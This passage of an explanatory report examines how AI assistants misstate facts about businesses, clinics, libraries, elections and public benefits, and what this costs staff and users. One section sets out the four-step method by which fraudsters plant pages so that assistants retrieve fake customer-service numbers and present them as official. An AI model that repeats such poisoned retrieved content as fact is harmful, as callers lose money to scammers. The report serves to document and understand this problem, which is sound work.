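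The scoring works claim by claim. First, a small classifier sets aside any answer in which the model abstained. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each remaining answer into single claims and checks every claim against the facts in the reference answer. The score then combines two quantities:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer (at most 1)

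score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer on how to claim a benefit contains five facts. A model makes eight claims, and the reference supports four of them. Its precision is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and its score is (2 × 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. The score is lower when a model adds unsupported claims or makes too few supported ones.

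The score depends on how many claims the short reference answer supports, which can differ from how many are true. In the example, the other four claims might be false, or they might be true but missing from the reference answer, and the score would be 0.62 either way. The score can also be too high, because the formula doesn't check whether the supported claims cover different facts. A model that only stated one correct fact five times would score a perfect 1 if the splitting step kept the repeats.

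When the models answered without seeing any examples first, average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. For every model, the median, or middle score, was higher than the average. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.33. This gap means most answers were very good and a minority were very bad. If 85% of answers scored 0.95 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.34, which nearly matches the reported results. Other mixtures would fit too, but the pattern is worrying for someone claiming a benefit, because a run of good answers gives them little reason to doubt a bad one.

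The models almost never abstained. The highest rate was 1.4%, for Kimi K2, and Qwen3-32B never did. Because the classifier wrongly labels about 0.7% of ordinary answers as abstentions, only Kimi K2's rate was distinguishable from classifier error. The category was also broad and included answers that pointed out a mistaken assumption in the question.

Models also wrote far more than gov.uk does. Claude 4.5 Haiku made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. When given three examples of shorter answers, six of the eleven models wrote less, and five of those six scored lower. Asking an assistant for a short answer may therefore remove correct information as well as padding.

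Llama 3.1 8B, which judged the answers, was also one of the eleven models tested, and it ranked third, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2. This casts doubt on its judging, because a model that small is probably not more accurate on British benefit rules than a leading commercial one. Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. They also compared its verdicts with human ones on a sample of 100 outputs and found only minor differences, so the general level of the scores is more trustworthy than the order of the models.

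The test is best read as a measure of how assistants answer questions about public services without looking anything up. Most people no longer use these models that way. GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers from the government's current pages.

### Voting rules

Election offices, like clinics, set deadlines and ask for documents, and several groups have tested whether assistants describe these requirements correctly. The early results were poor. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), expert testers rated about half of the answers from several models inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

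Error rates had fallen a good deal by the end of 2025, at least for the most widely used products. States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common voter questions, such as how to register and when the primary is, and checked the answers against official state websites. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the testers found no errors in 402 more responses.

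The 0% needs qualification. The later round covered three states instead of six. Around February 2, Google also replaced its summaries with a plain list of links for many election searches. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, with no summary that could give a wrong deadline. Many of the accurate answers were also incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 89% of the time. It mentioned the state's election website, where a voter could check the rules, in only 39% of its responses.

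Eight months later, another group found many errors. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes research that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the American midterm elections. The researchers asked seven assistants questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated at least one inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day.

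The gap between those two figures matters for the correction burden because, by this count, more than half of the wrong answers would probably not have made anyone do the wrong thing. Only the rest would lead to a wasted journey or an argument with a clerk.

Error rates varied more between assistants than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each of the seven assistants answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the American public radio network NPR, describes a case in which Claude listed registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted them could have missed the chance to register.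 OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings, which also included a separate test by its reporters.

Claude did worst in this test but had the lowest share of wrong answers in Seer's, possibly because the two tests asked different kinds of questions. Seer noticed that Claude often answered from its training data instead of citing web pages. That works well enough for an agency's founding year, but a deadline learned in training may be from the last election. If this explanation is right, an assistant's accuracy on stable facts is a poor guide to its accuracy on facts that change, such as opening hours or fees.

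The difference between ChatGPT's scores, 0% in one test and about 10% in the other, is harder to explain. The researchers used different questions and states, and the October test explicitly counted outdated answers. Rules and dates may also have changed between February and October. Still, the results rule out a steady decline in errors that an election office could rely on.

In the October research, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

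The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, used a more systematic design in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). ISD asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. Fifteen were ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five raised disputed claims about past elections. A week after the report was published, Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that a new study had found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. The timing suggests that this was ISD's study. Because that rate includes incomplete answers, it is comparable to the 30% in the clinic example but not to the 13.9%.

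The highest British figure, 34.1%, has a similar problem because it combines errors about voting rules with errors about politicians. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports it as the share of chatbot answers about elections that contained factual errors in Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations*. Demos, a London think tank, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before Scotland's 2026 election. The chatbots made errors about the election date and whether voters needed to bring identification, and they invented a candidate and an expenses scandal. The error rate for voting rules alone could be higher or lower than 34.1%. Including Replika may also have raised the average, though people mainly use it for companionship and would probably not ask it about voting.

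### Organizations and people that do not exist

Some assistants have even sent people to organizations that never existed. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) tested chatbots on questions about voting with a disability. Every model made something up at least once, and one of the inventions was a disability rights organization. Chatbots have also invented a stroke association in Singapore and community groups for newcomers to Canada.

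Chatbots also make mistakes about doctors. In a 2024 test, researchers asked chatbots to recommend oculoplastic surgeons, who operate on the eyelids and the area around the eyes. The researchers had to exclude 19.8% of the 672 suggestions, in some cases because the doctor did not exist. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

Assistants can also give the wrong web address for a real company. In 2025 the security firm Netcraft asked a language model where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. Of the 131 addresses it gave, 34% did not belong to the brand. Some had no owner, so a fraudster could register one and wait for the brand's customers to visit.

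When a chatbot invents an organization, the error creates an unusual correction burden because there are no staff to receive complaints. A person looking for help finds a dead phone number and may conclude that no such help exists, while a real charity nearby that offers it never learns that someone was looking.

### The rates side by side

The rates below should not be averaged or ranked, since almost every row counts something different.

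| Study | Date of test or publication | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCi | 2026 | Chain-store profiles that did not match Google Maps | About 32% on ChatGPT and Perplexity, 0% on Gemini |
| Seer Interactive | May–June 2026 | Inaccurate responses about one marketing agency, out of all responses | 2.8% |
| Oumi | Early 2026 | AI Overviews with the wrong answer to a trivia question | About 9% |
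| Majithia and colleagues | February 2026 | Agreement of claims with answers based on gov.uk | Average score of 0.75–0.87 |
| States United | Late 2025, then early 2026 | Answers to voters' questions with a factual error | 7–8%, then 0% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Answers on how to vote that were inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% (5.9% could mislead a voter) |
| Demos | 2026 | Answers about elections and candidates with a factual error | 34.1% |
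| Proof News | 2024 | Voting answers that most testers rated inaccurate | About half |
| Netcraft | 2025 | Login addresses that did not belong to the brand | 34% |
| Oculoplastic surgeon study | 2024 | Recommended surgeons that researchers had to exclude | 19.8% |

### What the studies leave out

None of these studies gives a rate for how often chatbots overstate an organization's services, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Seer's 109 responses come closest, but they concern one company and mix overstatements with inventions. CDT gives a single example of a similar error in public services, in which a chatbot said election officials must provide curbside voting, where staff bring a ballot out to the voter's car.

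It is hard to count how often assistants overstate what an organization does, because the scorer needs to know what the organization does not do. A scorer can check a clinic's phone number on Google Maps but can rarely find out there whom the clinic turns away. Checking claims against a web page has the same weakness. If a charity helps only tenants facing eviction but its page mentions "legal advice for tenants," a lenient judge will accept the claim that it advises tenants in general.

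A researcher could run a better test by asking staff at 200 clinics and charities which services people wrongly expect them to offer, putting ordinary questions about those services to several assistants, and having the staff mark the answers. This would cost more than comparing profiles with Google Maps, but a receptionist could probably list the common misunderstandings in ten minutes.

The studies also leave out small organizations. SOCi tested chains, Seer tested itself, and the public-service studies tested national guidance and election rules. None of them measured how accurately assistants describe an independent clinic's fees, a food bank's referral rules or a local crisis line's hours, where a wrong answer could do far more harm than a wasted trip. They also didn't measure how often assistants confuse one organization with another. The main source for that rate is still LLM Listed's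 press release.

To estimate how many people are misinformed, an organization also needs to know how often people ask about it. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time about a village clinic, and five people ask about the clinic each month, it will misinform one patient every two months on average. If it is wrong only 1% of the time about a national retailer, but gets 10,000 questions a month, it will misinform about 100 customers a month. When an organization doesn't run the assistant itself, the assistant's maker holds the records that would show how many people ask.

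## What does it cost staff and the organizations they work for?

When a customer asks for something that a chatbot made up, the burden falls first on the employee who has to say no. The organization can stand by that refusal, honour the false offer, or change what it sells to match. The right choice depends on what the chatbot promised, since a software company can add a feature more easily than a clinic can hire a doctor.

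### Refusing: Stefanina's

Stefanina's is a family pizzeria that has been open in Wentzville, Missouri, for more than 25 years. In August 2025 customers started asking for specials they had seen in Google's AI Overviews, such as a second pizza for $4 with any small pizza, or a large for the price of a small. According to PMQ, a trade magazine for pizzerias, Google's AI also got some of the menu wrong.

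KTVI (2025), a local television station, describes one of these conversations. Eva Gannon, the manager, was working her weekly shift in the dining room when a customer asked for a pizza special she had never heard of. She checked with other managers in case she had missed something. The customer repeated the search on his phone but got a different answer. By then several people had spent time on the request, and they could no longer see the original answer.

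On August 12, Stefanina's asked customers on Facebook to stop using Google's AI to look up its specials. The restaurant complained of "angry customers yelling at our employees" and said it would not honour the deals. The AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews Reportedly Misrepresented Pizza Specials at Stefanina's in Wentzville, Missouri* (2025) reproduces the post. Stefanina's also tried to contact Google but, KTVI reports, received only "inadequate responses."

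In WSB-TV's *Restaurant is fighting fake deals generated by Google AI*, Gannon explained that she refused because a small family business could not afford to honor the deals. Every $4 pizza would have cost the restaurant money. Giving in once could also have made the next refusal harder, and a happy customer's review of the $4 pizza would have given Google's system a real page to cite.

The $4 deal may not have been entirely made up. Gannon told KTVI that the restaurant had never offered it, but she also mentioned an offer it had only ever run on Wednesdays and said information from decades ago might still be online. Google's AI may have overstated the Wednesday offer or repeated an outdated one. Either way, the person at the counter still had to refuse the deal.

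The press reports don't give the number of complaints or any lost sales, so the extent of the harm to Stefanina's is unknown. The restaurant also benefited. Its post drew 409 reactions and 106 comments, followers expressed support, and television coverage gave it some free publicity. Gannon was glad that Google recommended the restaurant to people nearby. She worried more about a wrong closing time, which could lead someone to arrive at midnight, find the door locked, and make an angry call afterwards.

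### Changing the product: Soundslice

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. In 2025 its developers began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the log of failed scans, as Holovaty recounts in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025). The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a simple guitar notation that is typed with ordinary keyboard characters and that Soundslice had never supported.

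Adrian Holovaty, who runs the scanner, was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT and saw it tell users to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. New users were signing up for a feature that did not exist, and their first experience of the site was a failed upload.

The company considered putting up notices telling people to ignore ChatGPT, but instead it built the feature, which had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of software to write that year. It also changed the text on the scanner's screen to mention the feature. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* calls the result "gaslight driven development." Willison remarks in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that building the feature was easier than persuading OpenAI to correct the model.

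Holovaty was happy to add a useful tool but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way." His discomfort is reasonable, because ChatGPT had created part of the apparent demand by sending people to the site to upload files, and higher-priority work had to wait.

Soundslice was also lucky in the kind of error it faced. It could write the importer once and serve every later user at almost no extra cost, whereas Stefanina's would have lost money on each pizza. Soundslice's log also kept pictures of the conversations that had misled people. A clinic that learns from callers about nonexistent walk-in hours has no such record, and it can't start seeing walk-in patients without finding someone to treat them.

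### Honouring, and what nobody can honour

Strictly, honouring a false offer means giving the customer the invented price or service on the spot. Neither Stefanina's nor Soundslice did that, and Air Canada's compensation in *Moffatt* was for a misstatement by its own chatbot, not an outside assistant. A shop that accepts a discount invented by an outside assistant has little reason to announce it, because more people would then ask for it, so news reports probably miss most such cases.

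A possible example comes from Jurilovca, a commune in eastern Romania. On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches of tourists arrived for a festival of Lipovan borscht, a local soup, but nobody had organized the festival that year. Others came in their own cars, according to Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026). The mayor, Eugen Ion, asked ChatGPT about the festival, and it answered that the festival was taking place that weekend, as Tescan reports in *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026).

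Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) credits the mayor with saving the situation. A village may be able to look after unexpected visitors, but it can hardly organize a festival the same afternoon, so it can provide at most part of what they came for.

ChatGPT was only one of the causes. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) says the false news began on social media and ChatGPT then confirmed it. DCNews' *Sute de turiști au ajuns la un Festival al Borșului Lipovenesc* (2026) also mentions travel agencies. A coach company could have prevented the wasted trip by phoning the town hall first.

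A tour company published an AI-written article in July 2025 that recommended hot springs in Weldborough, Tasmania, according to Ynetnews' *Tourists traveled to paradise hot springs in Tasmania*. The town has no hot springs, only a freezing river. Supercar Blondie's *Tourists keep turning up to an AI landmark that doesn't exist* reports that Kristy Probert, who owns the local hotel, had to answer daily phone calls and explain to a group of 24 visitors who had detoured to bathe that there was only a river. Travel Tomorrow reports that some visitors became increasingly angry.

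The source was an article rather than an assistant, so the company was able to take it down, and did. The case is still useful because the false claim was not about Probert's hotel. Visitors asked there because it was open and had a telephone. For the same reason, a tourist office would probably be the first to hear about an invented waterfall.

### Libraries and archives

Libraries and archives face a steady load of this work because their staff usually have to search for a document before they can say it does not exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which keeps a large historical archive, warns in its *Important notice* that AI assistants may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives the examples of the *Journal of International Relief* and the International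 Humanitarian Digital Repository, neither of which exists.

An invented ICRC catalogue number is a misstatement about the ICRC because it implies that the archive holds something it does not. Much of the evidence from libraries concerns invented articles and books, which are not claims about any particular library but which librarians still have to look for.

The searches can take a lot of work. American Ancestors, an American family-history organization, reports in *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogical Research* that a genealogy researcher asked its staff to find a marriage record that ChatGPT had described. The staff searched their databases, then checked the exact pages ChatGPT had named in the city record books, and found nothing. The claim was worth checking because ChatGPT had suggested sensible places to look. The University of Essex tells its library users that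 requests to borrow non-existent items from other libraries "can waste significant staff time."

Knowing when to stop searching is also hard. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that she can't prove a reference is false, only say where she would expect to find it and that it isn't there. Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly certain that any citation a reader sent her existed somewhere.

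Losing that certainty makes further searching less worthwhile. Suppose a quick search finds 90% of real articles and none of the invented ones. If 99% of the references people bring in are real, a reference that the quick search misses still has a 91% chance of being real (0.099 ÷ 0.109), so the librarian should keep looking. If only 70% are real, the chance falls to 19% (0.07 ÷ 0.37), and most further searching is wasted. But a librarian who stops after the quick search will turn away some people whose obscure article does exist.

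Sarah Falls, who leads the Library of Virginia's work with researchers, told Vergano that the library will ask people to vet their sources and disclose which ones came from AI, and will probably limit the time staff spend verifying them. She said it is much harder to prove that a unique record, such as a single letter, does not exist.

The library estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. The share with false citations could be higher or lower, because only some of those questions contain one, and people can also copy invented citations into emails they write themselves. AI-written messages are also difficult to recognize. When someone asked the National Archives in Britain how many of its freedom of information requests involved AI, it replied that it had no way of knowing.

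The Library of Virginia also suggests on its blog that AI tools may now produce made-up information less often than the first chatbots did, even though it receives a growing number of emails that appear to be AI-generated. If the share of citations that are false halves while the number of AI-written questions triples, staff still have 50% more false citations to check.

Some of this work has other causes. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media (*Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*) that people had been asking for invented books since late 2022, but that requests rose in summer 2025 after newspapers printed an AI-generated reading list. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, notes that people garbled citations long before AI. An 1887 paper by the Czech doctor Jaroslav Hlava circulated for decades under the author name "O. Uplavici,"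 which is actually the paper's title and means "About Dysentery." Ojala had expected requests for non-existent articles to fall as the hallucination problem became better known, but they have kept coming.

### Abuse and lost trust

Staff report losing people's trust as well as time. beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* relays early results from a survey by the Library Freedom Project, an American group that works with libraries. Librarians said that people treated them like robots in online chats and became defensive when a librarian questioned a chatbot's recommendation. Some people seemed to trust the chatbot more than the librarian.

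In its notice, the ICRC addresses a more serious suspicion by telling readers that a missing reference does not mean the organization is withholding information. Someone searching for a relative in wartime records could easily suspect this if a chatbot had supplied a convincing file number. A librarian can show a student that a journal has no such issue, but when an archive denies having a file, the searcher cannot tell from the denial whether the file is imaginary or secret.

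The surveys are too limited to show how common any of this is. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, conclude that library work is shifting towards "verification and repair," but their data are 19 comments from Reddit threads they started themselves. People with a grievance are more likely to reply to such threads. Librarians may also be critical of AI already. In a survey that Jane Friedman describes, about a third of librarians did not use AI and had no plans to, compared with 20% of all respondents.

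### Clinics, pharmacies and helplines

A receptionist can answer a question about walk-in hours faster than an archivist can search for a letter. But if the patient has already travelled and may be in pain, the receptionist also has to decide whether to fit them in or find another clinic. If the assistant told someone that a pharmacy gives a certain vaccine without a prescription, the pharmacist would first have to check whether the rules had changed, much as Gannon checked with her managers.

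A chatbot's misstatement about a helpline could harm someone who never saw it. Suppose a charity's line for tenants facing eviction has one adviser on duty, and a chatbot has described it as a general legal helpline. Each caller with a question about a parking fine occupies the line for a few minutes, during which a tenant with a court date the next day can't get through. The adviser's timesheet would record only the minutes spent on those calls, not the tenant's failed attempt.

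Software support desks face the same problem as Soundslice but do not always have the same options. When a customer reports a nonexistent feature as broken, the agent may first try to reproduce the fault.

### An illustration of staff time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that outside assistants give 2,000 answers about a clinic each month, 5% of them are wrong, 30% of the people who get a wrong answer contact the clinic because of it, and each contact takes six minutes.

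2,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 30 contacts

30 × 6 minutes = 180 minutes, or three hours of staff time a month

Researchers have measured error rates, but not for local clinics, and the other inputs are guesses. The nearest evidence on how people respond to wrong answers is about whether they know AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans in which 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, but people who believe this can still drive to a clinic because of a wrong answer.

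| Input | Value in the example | What the evidence offers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the clinic each month | 2,000 | Only the assistants' makers have the records |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 5% | Published rates from 0% to about a third, for other kinds of subject |
| Share of wrong answers that lead to a contact | 30% | Surveys of awareness, which do not measure it |
| Minutes per contact | 6 | Staff accounts that call the time significant but give no minutes |

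A survey could fill in the last row. Edwards (2025) passed on an invitation in *Call for Participation* from researchers at SUNY Brockport, a state university in New York, to library staff who handle requests for articles that do not exist. Having staff log their minutes as they work would be better, because people remember the worst requests most clearly.

Modest changes to the guesses greatly change the estimate. If 3% of answers are wrong, 10% of those lead to a contact and each contact takes two minutes, the clinic loses 12 minutes a month. If the figures are instead 10%, 50% and 15 minutes, it loses 25 hours. Anyone who quotes a single figure for the staff time that assistants waste has chosen values for these inputs, even if they don't state them.

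Three hours a month is also a small cost for one clinic. At $20 an hour it comes to $60, so a manager might sensibly ignore it rather than pay for a service that monitors what assistants say. But if 10,000 clinics each lost three hours, the total would be 30,000 hours a month, about as much as 190 full-time employees work, even though no single clinic would have much reason to complain.

The calculation leaves out people who respond to a wrong answer by going elsewhere. If an assistant says a clinic has closed, hardly anyone will phone to argue, so staff will spend almost no time on the error, but the clinic will lose patients. Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts were a loss of this kind. A misstatement that drives people away can therefore do more damage than an invented discount while causing fewer complaints.

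### Do assistants save more calls than they cause?

Assistants also answer questions that people would otherwise ask staff, so the fair comparison is between the contacts they cause and those they prevent. In the clinic example, 1,900 of the 2,000 answers are right. If an ordinary call about opening hours takes two minutes, the assistants need to prevent 90 calls a month to make up for the three hours, which is fewer than one call for every 20 right answers.

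| Share of answers that are wrong | Contacts caused | Staff time caused | Two-minute calls needed to offset it | Share of right answers that must prevent a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 36 minutes | 18 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 30 | 3 hours | 90 | 4.7% |
| 30% | 180 | 18 hours | 540 | 39% |

It is plausible that AI assistants save staff more time than they take up at an organization they usually describe correctly. This is much less plausible at a clinic or charity that differs from others of its type, because assistants may be wrong about it far more often.

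A chatbot's answer prevents a call only if the person would otherwise have phoned. Many people who ask ChatGPT for a clinic's hours would otherwise have checked its website or Google Maps. Some of the 30 misinformed people would also have called anyway, so the misstatement made their calls longer and less pleasant but did not add to the number of calls.

The available figures on time saved come from organizations' own chatbots. Ask Mona's *Offices du tourisme*, a French company's sales page for tourist-office chatbots, claims that its clients save an average of 37 hours a month. The company has an interest in that number and does not compare it with the time spent correcting mistakes. In *Ask George*, Mahe quotes a restaurateur whose new restaurant, Madrina, was getting more than 15 calls at once, and callers got a busy signal. An AI phone system could take up to 100 calls at a time and give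 directions and opening hours. The restaurant later went back to a person because the system seemed "cold," a complaint about hospitality, not accuracy.

At an Australian bank, by contrast, calls and overtime went up for the remaining support staff after the bank replaced some of their colleagues with AI, according to ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. The site reports that the bank apologized to the people it had dismissed and asked them to return. The account is only a few lines long, and the same article wrongly places Stefanina's in Montana, so it is weak evidence of how much the calls rose or why.

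None of these cases shows how many calls an outside assistant prevents. An organization can compare its phone records from before and after it installs its own chatbot, and remove the chatbot if the numbers get worse. But ChatGPT and AI Overviews arrived everywhere at roughly the same time, so a clinic can't compare itself with a similar clinic whose patients don't have them.

Outside assistants can also add work when their answers are correct. McQuirter (2026), in *AI for Archival Research?*, writes that AI searches bring the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware to the attention of researchers who might not have noticed it. The same searches also send people after material that does not exist or that archivists have not yet processed. The museum welcomes the new researchers, but its reference staff have to answer both groups, and a simple count of enquiries would not separate them.

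Staff can't easily judge from experience whether outside assistants help more than they hurt. A receptionist hears about it when a patient has read something false, but not when a patient has read the right hours and turned up on time, so accounts from the front desk will tend to make these assistants look worse than they are. A manager who sees only that calls are falling can make the opposite mistake, because some people who stopped calling may have believed a wrong answer and gone elsewhere.

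## What does it cost users, and can they be expected to check?

Some of the harm from a wrong answer falls on the user alone, not on the organization's staff. People usually respond that the user should have checked. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the user stands to lose, how long checking takes, and whether anything about the answer gives a reason to doubt it.

### Journeys, deadlines and benefits

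The coach parties in Jurilovca and Weldborough lost part of a day out. Most evidence of wasted journeys consists of anecdotes like these, because a patient who finds a clinic shut usually goes home without reporting it.

Wrong advice about public services can do far more harm than a wasted trip. The Open Data Institute, a British research body that helped build the CitizenQuery test, has published some of the wrong answers. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, produced the false claim that someone raising an orphaned child could not get Guardian's Allowance, a British benefit, if they received other benefits for the child. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding a former partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order, which could have led a parent to pay for one needlessly. Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which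 determines what return it must file and when.

The people in these questions were imaginary, so the answers show only what users could lose. If a benefit is worth £20 a week, a carer who wrongly believes she doesn't qualify loses £1,040 a year until somebody corrects her. People who wrongly believe they qualify tend to lose less. Qwen3-32B also told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. She might waste an afternoon on the application, but she would learn from the refusal that she couldn't get the grant.

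### How fraudsters' phone numbers get into answers

The best-documented losses of money involve fake customer service numbers. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the case of Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas. He needed a shuttle to a cruise ship and couldn't find Royal Caribbean's number in its app, so he searched Google and called the number in an AI Overview. The man who answered knew the prices and pickup points for Royal Caribbean's shuttles in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day he found two bogus charges on his credit card. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

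An assistant does not need to invent a number like this, because fraudsters plant it on the web for the assistant to find. Gizmodo describes the method, based on research by the security company Aurascape:

1. The fraudster writes a page around a likely search, such as "Delta Airlines customer support number." The page uses a list or a question-and-answer format and repeats the airline's name and the false number several times.
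2. The fraudster puts the page on a site that search systems rank highly. This could be a hacked government or university site, or a site where anyone can post, such as YouTube or Yelp.
3. A customer asks for the airline's number. The assistant searches the web and retrieves the planted page because it matches the question closely.
4. The model presents the number as the airline's own.

An airline's helpline on a university website looks odd in a list of search results, but an AI-written answer may hide that clue by showing only the number. Graphika, a company that tracks online manipulation, found an AI Overview that mixed a fraudster's number for Apple Pay with genuine advice. The Overview drew on PDF files that fraudsters had planted on websites they had probably hacked. Graphika traced the number through near-identical scams back to 2016, long before AI Overviews existed.

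Some large losses involve no AI. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that a traveller lost more than $12,000 after calling a fake airline number found through Google, and it attributes such scams to sponsored advertisements. In other cases, AI's role is unclear. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, describes Marcia Hannon, who was trying to change Swiss International Air Lines flights for a group of six people in their 70s and 80s. The number on her tickets was disconnected, and she spent over an hour in the website's chat queue without moving forward. She then called a number that Google displayed and signed a form bearing the airline's logo. American Express had already flagged the resulting $4,500 charge as suspicious. Couch-Friedman says that AI Overviews present fake numbers as official ones, but says only that Google displayed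 the number Hannon called.

Rivlin and Hannon both had a card company to help them. Couch-Friedman, who handles such complaints for a travel website, says refunds are becoming less common.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three security researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Taking down a planted page may not help, because assistants can still find archived copies. When the researchers reported the problem, Google replied that misleading AI answers fell outside its reward programme for security flaws, and OpenAI closed the report because it could not reproduce the findings. The attacks are widespread, judging by the count of brands, but that count doesn't measure how many users see a fake number, and Gizmodo's quick tests didn't produce one.

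Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* comes closer to measuring an error rate. The agency used 178 questions about brands across seven AI models and found that 91% produced a phone number but only 64% matched the brand's customer service page. Seer also reports that the least accurate model scored 68%, which is impossible if the average was 64%. The figures roughly fit if the 64% is a share of all questions, including the 9% that produced no number. In that case, about 27% of questions produced a wrong number, rather than the 36% in the title.

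Most of those numbers may be harmless, because a number that doesn't match can be old or belong to another department. Android Authority reports a Reddit user's complaint that an AI Overview sent one company's customers to another business. Sometimes there is no correct number to give. Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company, has no customer phone line, but Tech Edition (2025) found that Google's AI Mode listed three numbers for it. One was for businesses joining Swiggy as partners, and the other two were not in any official directory.

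Fake shops are a similar problem. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky websites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers or sold knockoffs, and small brands were the most affected.

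### Errors that nobody notices

Rivlin learned of the fraud from his card statement. Some victims may never find out. Globes reports that the fake call centres offer to do genuine tasks for far more than the official price, so a customer whose flight gets changed may just think the airline is expensive.

False denials are even harder to detect. Patients who are wrongly told that a clinic doesn't take walk-ins stay home, and neither they nor the clinic learns of the mistake. Leaving the clinic out of a list of local clinics has the same effect, because readers won't notice that a name is missing unless they already know it.

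Suppose an assistant wrongly tells 20 people that a clinic offers one service, and wrongly tells 20 others that it doesn't offer another. Fifteen people from the first group turn up, and one from the second phones anyway. The receptionist hears about the first error 15 times and the second only once, although the assistant made each error 20 times.

This also means that a maker that responds only to complaints will work mainly on false promises. The simplest way to reduce them is to make the assistant say "no" more often, which could increase false denials while reducing complaints. To find false denials, an organization has to read its own chatbot's logs or ask outside assistants test questions.

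### How often people open the sources

Google's standard defence is that users can look further. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* quotes a spokesperson as saying that people "can easily visit links to learn more." In *Moffatt*, however, a tribunal did not expect Air Canada's passenger to check the airline's own chatbot against the rest of its website.

People seldom click the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Users clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with a summary (26%)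 than on pages without one (16%).

Longer searches and questions produce more summaries, so searches that show a summary may differ from those that don't. To account for this, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the same Pew data with a statistical model that adjusts for the wording of the search and each user's habits. For short searches not worded as questions, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high when a summary appeared, and the odds of ending the session were 1.6 times as high. For searches worded as questions, the odds of ending the session were only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference. The researchers also collected the summaries in April, after the searches, and some may have changed by then.

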